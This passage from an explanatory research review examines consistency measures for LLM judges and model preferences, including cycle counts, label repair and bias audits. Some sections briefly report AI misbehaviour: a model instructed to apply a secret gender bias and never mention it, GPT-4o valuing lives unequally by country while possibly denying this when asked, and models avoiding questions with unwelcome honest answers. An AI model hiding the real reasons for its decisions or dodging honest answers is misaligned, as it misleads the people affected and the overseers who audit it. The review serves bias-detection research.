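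The rate also depends on the size of the set. When Llama 3.1 70B judged answers separately on factuality, coherence and helpfulness, it contradicted itself in 18% of sets of three answers and 45% of sets of four. The rate was higher for sets of four because each contains four triples and a contradiction in any of them counts against the whole set, not because the judge was less consistent.

| Study and judge | Treatment of ties | Unit | Rate |
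|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar, GPT-4o-mini | No ties | Triples | 1.3% to 2.6% |
| Gupta and Kumar, GPT-4o-mini | No ties | Articles with eight summaries | 43% to 53% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | No ties | Triples from similar models | 2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Close calls are ties | Triples from similar models | 8.5% |
| Brocai and Becker, GPT-5.4 mini | Changed winners are ties | Triples | 9.9% to 13.8% |
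| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Changed winners are ties | Sets of four | 11.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Changed winners are ties | Sets of five | 24.3% |

The table's contradiction rate for GPT-5.4 mini is several times the rate for the much older GPT-4o-mini, but the two rates are not comparable because the models judged different texts under different rules. To compare the models, a researcher would have to give both the same pairs in both orders, apply one tie rule, and report cycles and contradictions that involve ties separately, each as a share of all triples. Publishing the individual verdicts would also let other researchers recalculate the rates under their own rules.

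## Do consistency scores predict better judgement?

Counting contradictions is an easy way to compare judge models because it requires only their choices, not the right answers. But it helps in choosing a judge only if the models that contradict themselves least also judge best.

Three kinds of evidence would support a consistency score. The score should stay about the same when researchers repeat the test with new samples or wordings. It should agree with an outside standard, such as human rankings or known right answers, though even the experiments on people provided only weak evidence of this kind. If it is meant to detect bias, it should also change when researchers plant a bias in a model. Psychologists call a test reliable if its results are steady and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, so a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

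### Three consistency scores

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, compared consistency scores with both steadiness and human judgement. Ten models, all now old, chose the more coherent of two summaries, the more relevant of two search results, and the later of two events in a story. The researchers calculated three scores:

s_tran(K) = sets of K options without a cycle / sets of K options sampled

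s_comm = pairs with the same winner in both orders / all pairs

s_neg = questions where negation reverses the answer / all questions

The first measures transitivity, usually with five options at a time. The second measures order invariance, which the paper calls commutativity. The third measures negation invariance. For example, a judge that picks summary A as more coherent should pick B when asked which is less coherent.

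Choosing by coin toss would score 50% on order invariance and negation invariance, but about 12% on transitivity with five options, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of choice fit a ranking. The paper gives the number of patterns as 2^K, which would be 32 for five options, fewer than the 120 rankings.

The paper's algorithm for transitivity presents each pair in one fixed order. A judge that always picked the first option would therefore score 100% on transitivity, as in Zhao and colleagues' test, but 0% on the other two measures, order invariance and negation invariance. Mistral 7B scored 95% on transitivity for summaries, but only 60% on order invariance and 51% on negation invariance.

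### Do consistent judges give steadier answers?

To measure steadiness, Liu and colleagues had each model reason step by step and answer the same question ten times. They call the share of answers that agreed with the majority "self-agreement". Models with higher transitivity also had higher self-agreement on all three tasks, and the researchers conclude that transitivity is a useful proxy for robustness.

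However, self-agreement is a form of consistency. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that it will rise as cycles become rarer, even if the judge's ranking doesn't improve. Suppose a judge gives A, B and C weights of 4, 2 and 1. As the first section showed, if it judges each of the three pairs once, its answers will form a cycle about 18% of the time. Its most likely answers to those pairs have an average probability of 71%. If the weights are 81, 9 and 1, the ranking is the same, but the average probability rises to 93% and the cycle rate falls to 2%. Both measures improve because the judge has become more decisive.

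Decisiveness matters because a judge that keeps changing its answer must often be wrong, but a decisive judge can still be wrong. A judge that reversed every verdict of a perfect judge would always pick the worse answer, yet it would have the same scores for transitivity, order invariance, negation invariance and self-agreement. Telling the two apart therefore requires an outside standard.

### Do consistent judges agree with people?

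Liu and colleagues also tested whether order invariance predicted agreement with human judgements. They had GPT-4-Turbo write ten versions of the question for each task. For nearly every model and task, the versions that produced higher order invariance also produced closer agreement with people.

Part of the link between consistency and accuracy is arithmetic. If a judge picks a different winner when the order of the options changes, one of its two answers must be wrong, so a judge that does this on 40% of pairs can be right at most 80% of the time across both orders. Cycles limit accuracy less, because a cycle among three options with a true ranking guarantees only that at least one of the three choices is wrong, and cycles are much rarer than changes of winner.

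The table compares the two measures using the scores that Liu and colleagues published for the ten models. It shows how closely each measure's ranking of the models matches their ranking by agreement with people, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The scores are for the models' direct answers, without step-by-step reasoning.

| Task | Transitivity | Order invariance |
|---|---|---|
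| Summaries | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Search results | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Order of events | −0.14 | 0.47 |

With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and none of the correlations for transitivity does. The paper gives two order-invariance scores for Phi-3-mini on summaries. Using the lower one reduces the correlation for order invariance from 0.93 to 0.81, which is still well above the figure for transitivity.

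The effect of step-by-step reasoning shows even more clearly that transitivity can fall without reducing agreement with people. On summaries, the reasoning lowered the transitivity of all ten models, from an average of 91% to 64%, while their average agreement with people stayed at about 66%. Llama 2 13B's transitivity fell from 87% to 56%, but its agreement with people rose from 58% to 67%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may introduce different standards for different comparisons. A team that used cycle counts to choose between the prompts with and without reasoning would have greatly overestimated the difference in quality.

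Transitivity might still matter when a program uses the choices to sort a list, because if A beats B and B beats C, the program may save time by never comparing A with C. Liu and colleagues had five models sort summaries this way and measured how well the results correlated with human rankings. Phi-3-mini, with 93% transitivity, did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 83%, even though GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with people slightly more often on single pairs. But the difference in correlation was tiny (0.339 against 0.335). Mistral 7B had the second-highest transitivity of the five and produced the worst ranking, with a correlation of 0.277. It also agreed with people least often on single pairs.

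### Close pairs dominate the scores

Brocai and Becker give a reason why contradictions may be a poor measure of a ranking's quality. Contradictions occur mostly between items with close scores, where they do the least damage. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 between two scores makes one result 20 times as likely as the other, so a reversed verdict on that pair is strong evidence of an error. With a gap of 0.1, the odds are only about 52 to 48, and a reversed verdict barely affects the ranking's quality.

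They illustrated this with simulated judges that each agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The more their errors fell on pairs that were far apart, the worse their overall rankings became.

They then fitted a ranking to the choices of each of their six small judges and compared it with human ratings of the school texts and student essays. This gave 12 results, one for each judge on each set of texts. The table shows how well different measures predicted which rankings would be accurate.

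| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy | p-value, corrected for five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both orders, all pairs | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Same winner in both orders, closest pairs | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Same winner in both orders, furthest pairs | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Rate of contradictory triples | −0.61 | 0.17 |

Judges that changed their winner more often when the order changed also tended to have more contradictory triples, with a correlation of 0.93. The two measures largely overlap, because every contradiction involved a tie and a changed winner counted as a tie. The study found no true cycles, so it cannot show whether they predict poor rankings.

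Models that contradicted themselves less often did not always match the human ratings better. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B contradicted itself on 27% of triples and GPT-5.4 nano on 11%, but their rankings matched the human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Ministral 3 14B had the lowest contradiction rate, at 5%, but its correlation of 0.79 was slightly lower than the 0.83 of Gemma 3 12B, which had a contradiction rate of 8%.

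Contradictions may still be informative. The correlation of −0.61 is fairly large and in the expected direction, and its p-value would have been about 0.04 if the researchers had tested no other measures. But 12 results from six judges are too few to settle the question, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their test could easily miss a moderate effect.

The best predictor also has a practical drawback, because the researchers needed human ratings of every text to find out which pairs are far apart. A team that has such ratings can compare the judge's ranking with them directly.

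A judge can rank candidates almost perfectly by merit and still discriminate when the decision is close, so close pairs may matter most in an audit of bias. For example, 100 candidates might form 50 pairs, each a man and a woman who are equally qualified, and a judge might rank all 100 by merit but always put the man first within a pair. The ranking would have a correlation of more than 0.999 with merit, but every woman would lose to the equally qualified man in her pair. If the employer had 25 jobs, the last one would go to a man because of his sex.

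### Training on repaired comparisons

If contradictions are errors, correcting them before training should produce a better judge. Liu and colleagues tested this with human comparisons of summaries. They reversed 10% of the training labels at random, then tried to correct the errors this introduced.

Their method gives each summary a score equal to its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It ranks the summaries by this score and generates a new set of comparisons from the ranking, including pairs that nobody had compared. This removed every contradiction and roughly doubled the number of comparisons, from 14,800 to 30,900. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3 8B on different versions of the data and tested each on 200 cases.

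| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Order invariance | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| With reversed labels | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, with negated questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the faulty labels. Repairing the labels raised transitivity by another 3.5 percentage points but left agreement with people unchanged. Only training on negated questions improved negation invariance, so improving one measure of consistency did not improve another.

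In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the amount of data equal. With the repaired labels, transitivity rose from 92.4% to 96.3%, but agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. They attribute the fall to information lost when they reduced the repaired data to make the amounts equal. With 200 test cases, the fall may also be due to chance.

Repair looked more useful for search results. Transitivity rose from 86.7% to 91.3%, and the correlation between the model's sorted lists and the reference rankings rose from 0.58 to 0.61. But the reference rankings came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the higher correlation shows closer agreement with another language model.

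The experiment was also favourable to repair because the errors were random. Reversing labels at random lowered the share of sets of five summaries with no cycle from 98.4% to 87.6%. Random errors tend to cancel out when a method counts wins and losses, but a bias does not, because it pushes many comparisons in the same direction.

### Are contradictory comparisons bad or just close?

Another way to clean the data is to remove the contradictory comparisons. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter for the comparisons that developers use to train judge models. The filter finds strongly connected components, which are groups of answers in which a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other. In a consistent ranking, no chain of wins leads from a lower-ranked answer to a higher-ranked one, so each answer forms a group of its own.

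Measures built on these groups can make a judge look much less consistent than the cyclic-triple rate does. Suppose a judge compares every pair of ten answers and makes one mistake, picking the worst answer over the best. Only eight of the 120 triples (7%) are cyclic. But the judge's choices form a chain from the best answer down to the worst and back to the best, so all ten answers belong to one group.

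Yu and colleagues report that training on the filtered data reduced non-transitivity by 13.8%. They also had people check the comparisons.

| Comparisons | Annotators agreed with each other | Model agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 34.4% | 51.2% |
| Kept | 52.6% | 80.6% |

People disagreed more often on the comparisons the filter discarded, and the model was less likely to match them there. Because the filter uses no human judgements, this is evidence that the model's contradictions carry information about something outside the model.

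Both differences would appear if the discarded comparisons were close calls. When two answers are almost equally good, people will disagree about which is better, and a model cannot agree with all of them. Agreement between annotators was low, at 34.4%, so close calls probably explain at least part of the result. Two annotators choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the 34.4% figure suggests that annotators could also call a tie or that more than two of them had to agree. If they chose at random among a win, a loss and a tie, two annotators would agree 33% of the time.

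The model may have judged badly as well. Researchers could check this by looking only at discarded comparisons on which the annotators agreed. If the model usually chose the same answer as the annotators, the filter mostly removes close calls, but if it often chose the other answer, the contradictions mark real mistakes.

If the filter removes mistakes, a new judge has better examples to learn from. But if it removes close calls, the remaining examples are just easier, which may make the judge more consistent without improving its judgement of difficult pairs. The 13.8% reduction doesn't show which happened, because it is another measure of consistency.

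### How repair can hide a bias

Judge models tend to rate longer answers higher regardless of quality, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes. Suppose a judge compares five answers, where A is the longest and worst and E is the shortest and best. The judge picks the longer answer in nine of the ten pairs, but it picks E over A because E is so much better.

This one correct choice creates three cycles, because E beats A, A beats B, C and D, and each of those three beats E. That makes 30% of the ten triples cyclic, more than coin tosses would produce on average. The smallest change that would make the choices consistent is to reverse this choice, the only one the judge got right. The judge then has no cycles and ranks the answers purely by length.

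Other cleaning methods have the same effect here. Liu and colleagues' method ranks A and B joint first, C third, and D and E joint last. This ranking generates eight comparisons, and the longer answer wins all of them. Removing every comparison that belongs to a cyclic triple would leave B over C, B over D and C over D, which the judge also decided by length.

Repair can reduce a bias if the judge usually decides by quality and only sometimes by length. The biased choices are then in the minority, and a ranking based on all the choices will tend to overrule them. Repair strengthens whichever criterion decides most of the comparisons, and the cycles do not show which one that is. Correcting directly for length is another option, which helped considerably in Xu and colleagues' rankings.

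The same can happen in hiring. If a judge model usually ranks men above women but makes an exception for an outstanding woman, repair may remove the exception. Liu and colleagues warn that logical consistency does not guarantee fairness. An auditor who receives only the repaired comparisons also can no longer look for a figure 8. Developers should therefore test the original choices for bias before repairing them, and keep a copy of the originals.

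### Planting a bias on purpose

The most direct way to validate a test for bias is to run it on a model with a known bias. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* for a method that doesn't use cycles. Their method looks for factors that change a model's decisions but don't appear as reasons in its written reasoning.

A language model reads sample applications and suggests attributes that might influence a decision, such as gender or the quality of the English. It then writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute, and the model under test decides on both. The method flags a hidden bias if significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other and the tested model cites the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

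To validate the method, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions for deciding on loans. For example, they might tell it to always approve men, always reject women and never mention gender. They planted a bias in each direction for 20 attributes, making 40 secret biases. In another 40 cases, they told the model to favour one side openly, so the method should not report a hidden bias.

| Planted bias | Cases | Correct results |
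|---|---|---|
| Secret | 40 | 34 (85%) |
| Open | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| Total | 80 | 74 (92.5%) |

The method correctly identified the direction of the bias in all 34 secret cases that it detected. Because each attribute appeared with opposite biases, it could not have done this just by picking up a preference the model already had. In the six cases it missed, the model's decisions changed significantly, but the method misclassified the attribute as one the model had cited openly.

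The test was easy in other respects. The instructions were all-or-nothing, whereas the hidden biases the researchers found in ordinary models changed loan approval rates by only 1.5 to 6 percentage points. They also chose the 20 attributes from ones the method had already suggested, so the test does not show whether the method would suggest an unexpected bias. The test included no cases without a planted bias, so it also does not show how often the method raises a false alarm.

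Arcuschin and colleagues also checked whether their results were stable by running the loan test on Gemma 3 12B five times with different random seeds. The method found a gender bias in all five runs, a bias towards fluent English in four and a bias towards ethnic minorities in two. It never found opposite biases in different runs.

Studies of consistency have tended to use weaker checks. *EigenBench* (2025) tested the quality of five models as judges by measuring how often their choices formed cycles or changed with the order of the options. Almost every measure improved when the researchers gave the judges a more structured procedure, which shows that the judges became more consistent but not that they judged better. Liu and colleagues deliberately added errors to their training data, but the errors were random.

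To test whether cycles reveal bias, researchers could plant a bias in a model by instruction. The model would choose between pairs drawn from four candidates, a man and a woman with each of two degrees, and would be told to follow a different rule in each condition.

| Planted rule | Cyclic triples | What the cycle test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 25% on average | Figure 8s in both directions equally often |
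| Rank every man above every woman | 0% | Nothing, although the model is biased |
| Pick the woman if the degrees match, the man if they differ | 50% | A figure 8 that points to men |
| Pick the man if the degrees match, the woman if they differ | 50% | A figure 8 that points to women |

Auditors could use the random rule to check for false alarms, and the rule that ranks every man first as a reminder of what the test cannot detect. The other two rules would let them check whether the test gets the direction right. If the test succeeded, that would show it can recognise the pattern, but not that biases learned in training produce it.

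The researchers should also test weaker versions of the rules, because real biases seldom determine every choice. If a model follows the third rule in 20% of its answers and otherwise picks at random, it will choose in the predicted direction 60% of the time. A complete figure 8 will then appear in about 13% of sets and its reverse in about 3%, and a few hundred sets would be enough to detect the difference. If the model follows the rule in only 5% of its answers, the rates are 7.6% and 5.1%, and the researchers would need roughly 1,600 sets for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

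## Do stronger models have more coherent values?

The number of comparisons an audit needs depends partly on how many cycles a model produces by chance. Two large studies found that stronger models produce fewer cycles. A third found that even strong models often make contradictory choices when researchers gradually vary one option.

### Fitting a ranking to 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two events at a time by answering "A" or "B". The 500 events included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Because 500 events form 124,750 pairs, the researchers used only about 9,000, mostly pairs that seemed close or whose events had appeared in few comparisons. They asked about each pair ten times in each order.

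They then gave each event a utility that varies from answer to answer around an average μ, with a variance of σ². The chance that a model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this formula lets utilities vary more for some events than for others. But it always gives the event with the higher average more than a 50% chance of being picked, so the fitted utilities cannot contain a cycle. The evidence for coherence is therefore how well the fitted utilities predict the model's choices.

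Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities they fitted to GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs held back for testing, compared with 50.3% when they fitted utilities to random answers. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more predictable choices and a lower rate of cycles, which was below 1% for the largest models.

That 1% may not be comparable with the cyclic-triple rates in earlier sections. The paper gives the logarithm of the cycle rate as −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for random answers. In base 10, these are rates of about 2.5% and 33%. Coin tosses should produce only 25%, so the researchers may have counted ties differently.

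Larger models were also more decisive. On average, GPT-4o gave its more common answer to a pair 90.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry example with weights of 81, 9 and 1 showed that cycles become rarer when a chooser becomes more decisive, even if its ranking stays the same. Fewer cycles therefore do not mean that a model's values have improved.

### A coherent ranking can be objectionable

Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to compare how much models value lives in different countries. The models chose between outcomes involving different numbers of people, and the researchers fitted a curve for each country:

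U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. To find an exchange rate, the researchers look for the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, about the same as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

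The researchers found roughly this rate for GPT-4o. The model also valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, Chinese lives above American ones, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians'. The researchers note that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

None of this requires a contradiction. With the curves in the example, a model would make these choices:

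| Choice | Utilities | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Americans or 1 Japanese person | 3.0 and 2.3 | 20 Americans |
| 1 Japanese person or 5 Americans | 2.3 and 1.6 | 1 Japanese person |
| 5 Americans or 1 American | 1.6 and 0 | 5 Americans |
| 1 Japanese person or 1 American | 2.3 and 0 | 1 Japanese person |

The choices fit a single ranking, so counting cycles would not reveal a problem. The unequal values become obvious only when comparing the same number of lives in different countries.

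The exact rate of ten to one depends on how well the curves fit, but the ranking behind it does not seem to depend on how the questions were worded. GPT-4o's utilities for different events stayed very similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, placed them after long software logs or changed the labels. But the essay competition described earlier suggests that such a ranking may not guide what a model does outside the test.

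If a model's ranking is biased but has no contradictions, removing contradictions cannot correct it. Mazeika and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Another language model played the assembly's members, using profiles from US census data. Llama's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell. The assembly's votes gave Llama an outside standard, but that standard can only be as fair as the simulated citizens.

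### Fewer cycles in choices between real tasks

Choosing to receive a kayak has no consequences for a model, because the event is hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models pick one of two tasks and then start work on it. One set of tasks had 200 questions, mostly real ones from the website Quora, and the other had 180 work assignments from nine sectors of the economy. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

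On the Quora questions, stronger models produced fewer cycles. The correlation between a model's score on a capability index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67. Stronger models also had stronger preferences, which may again explain part of the trend.

Position bias probably explains another part. The tasks in each pair appeared in random order, so a model that chose by position would produce as many cycles as one that chose at random. On the Quora questions, six models were biased enough toward one position to choose it at least 76% of the time when the two tasks were equally attractive. Four of these were among the six weakest models in the study. The researchers recalculated the correlations without the strongly biased models.

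| Tasks | Models | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, all models | 20 | −0.67 (p < 0.01) | −0.65 (p < 0.01) |
| Quora, without strong position bias | 14 | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
| Work, without strong position bias | 13 | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

The trend on Quora weakened, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. No significant trend remained on the work tasks. But with only 13 or 14 models, the study could easily miss a moderate trend.

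Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model. They argue that it should not matter whether cycles come from position bias or inconsistent values, because the models "are incoherent either way". This is reasonable for predicting whether a model will contradict itself in use, but less helpful for finding the cause, because a cycle that comes from position bias doesn't show how the model values the tasks.

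Mazeika and colleagues instead averaged over both orders of the options. They interpret position bias as a sign that a model is indifferent between the options but has to pick one. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it always chose the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always chose the car. Averaging turns the $3,000 case into a tie, and the fitted utilities predicted choices much better after this correction.

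Some of the preferences in Wang and colleagues' study were also undesirable. Models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time when the alternative was an otherwise similar question without an unwelcome answer.

### Varying one option by degrees

Suppose a model prefers A to B. If researchers improve A to make A+, the model should also prefer A+ to B. A model that picks A+ over A, A over B and B over A+ has produced a cycle.

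Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for such contradictions using events from Mazeika and colleagues' study. They turned each of 100 events into a ladder of seven versions, from the least to the most desirable, with the original in the middle. In one ladder, the versions range from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to a person feeling the most intense happiness of their life for ten minutes.

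The models first compared the versions within each ladder, and picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They then compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed statements, answering 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 series of seven win rates for each model. A series passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Across 16 model versions, some with reasoning on and others with it off, an average of 59.5% of the series passed. The share ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a short presentation of the study, gives an example from GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which compared the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death. The model became less likely to choose the person's happiness at two of the six steps, including the last, where that happiness rose from equalling the happiest moment of their life to exceeding it.

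The models did respond to the ladders. The win rate showed a statistically significant upward trend in 77.2% of the series. Most failures were interruptions in a generally sensible pattern.

### When a failure is not a cycle

A series can fail without containing a cycle. If A beats B in 18 of 20 answers and A+ beats B in 16, the win rate has fallen, but the model still usually picks A+ over B. This violates strong stochastic transitivity but not the weak form. A cycle in the majority choices would require the win rate to fall from above 50% to below it, for example from 14 wins to 6.

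The test counts both kinds of failure, and one changed answer out of 140 can make a series fail. The 40.5% of series that failed is therefore not a cycle rate. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0% or 100%, so a fall was probably either very small or large enough to complete a cycle.

A pass can also be uninformative. A model that would rather save the alligator than give anyone any amount of happiness will have a win rate of zero at every step, which counts as a pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning turned on, but only 58.0% of its series showed a significant upward trend. At least 22% of its series therefore passed without a significant rise. Those passes are consistent with coherent values, but they are weaker evidence of coherence than a steady rise.

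The lowest score, from GLM-4.5 Base, is also hard to interpret. This model had no training as an assistant, and the researchers scored it from the probabilities it assigned to each answer, not from the answers themselves. Calculated probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so a nearly flat series would be more likely to fail. Without this model, the average rises to 62.8%.

Ajayi and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check whether each step in a ladder changed only the intended property. Only nine of the 146 candidate ladders passed fully, and the researchers kept those with inconclusive results, so at least 91 of the final 100 were inconclusive. This matters less than it might seem, because if a model itself picks A+ over A, A over B and B over A+, its choices form a cycle however A and A+ differ.

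### Reasoning helped more than size

Six models took the test both with and without reasoning before they answered.

| Model | Series passed, reasoning off | Series passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

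Reasoning raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it made little difference to two other models and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by almost nine points, so it does not reliably help. The older models that Liu and colleagues tested became less transitive when they reasoned about summaries, although models trained to reason may behave differently.

Size did not predict the scores. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Among the models Wang and colleagues studied, those last two were at opposite ends of the capability index. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make the small models more consistent, but they did not test this.

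Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning, the models passed 89% of series about life and species but only 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But the test had only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so individual ladders may explain much of the difference.

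### Why a fixed set of items misses these contradictions

A fixed set of events normally contains only one version of each. A model can pass a transitivity test whether it ranks ten minutes of a person's happiness above or below saving an alligator, and the test doesn't measure how that ranking would change if the person were happier.

Adding more items would not help much if researchers still chose triples at random. The 100 ladders and 30 fixed statements contain 730 descriptions. Only about 2% of the possible triples include two versions of the same event, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of triples about unrelated events.

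The two kinds of result also use different units. A series has six steps and fails if there is a fall at any of them. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a fall, only about 60% of series would pass. Most steps can therefore go in the right direction even when four in ten series fail. Similarly, a judge with few cyclic triples can still have a cycle in most of the articles it assesses.

These differences make the findings compatible. Stronger models can contradict themselves less often on arbitrary items and still fail tests designed to find contradictions. For example, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models' choices between investment portfolios were transitive in 95.7% to 100% of the triples it tested. Yet adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two often changed the odds of a model choosing one of those two over the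 other.

Models have also made contradictory moral choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of stories that varied in severity and in the order of the options. No model was consistent on all 12. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking, and a mixture of rankings did not explain the choices better. DeepSeek's choices fitted a single ranking in nine of its 12 sets, but it never followed the ranking decisively.

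### What rarer cycles mean for an audit

A hidden preference is easier for an auditor to find when random cycles are rarer. Suppose bias adds a particular cycle in 2% of candidate sets. The table compares a model that also produces many random cycles with one that produces few.

| | Many random cycles | Few random cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Random cycles in each direction | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Cycles in the predicted direction | 14.5% | 2.5% |
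| Share of those that come from the bias | 14% | 80% |
| Sets needed for an 80% chance of detecting the bias | About 5,300 | About 600 |

The bias is equally common in both models, but it accounts for most of the predicted cycles only in the second.

The auditor cannot reuse the 0.5% from studies of kayaks and poverty rates, because a test for implicit preferences needs candidates who are about equally good. Even a strong model may choose between such candidates almost at random or by their position. The auditor therefore has to measure how often the reverse cycle occurs with the same candidates, and still has to control for position and wording.

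A cycle test cannot detect a bias that is part of the model's ranking, however coherent the model becomes. Matched applications can reveal such a bias, as in Rozado's study, and a ladder can measure its size. To build the ladder, the auditor could have the model choose between a woman and a fixed rival, adding a year to her experience each time until the model picks her, then repeat the process with a man. If the man needs four years of experience to win and the woman needs six, the model treats being male as worth about two years of experience.

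This measurement works only if the model has a clear switching point. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck had eight models play a game in which earning the most points brought a penalty, such as being shut down, and varied the penalty's severity. The models' choices tracked the severity in 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario, and the switching point fell within the tested range in only 15 of those 23.
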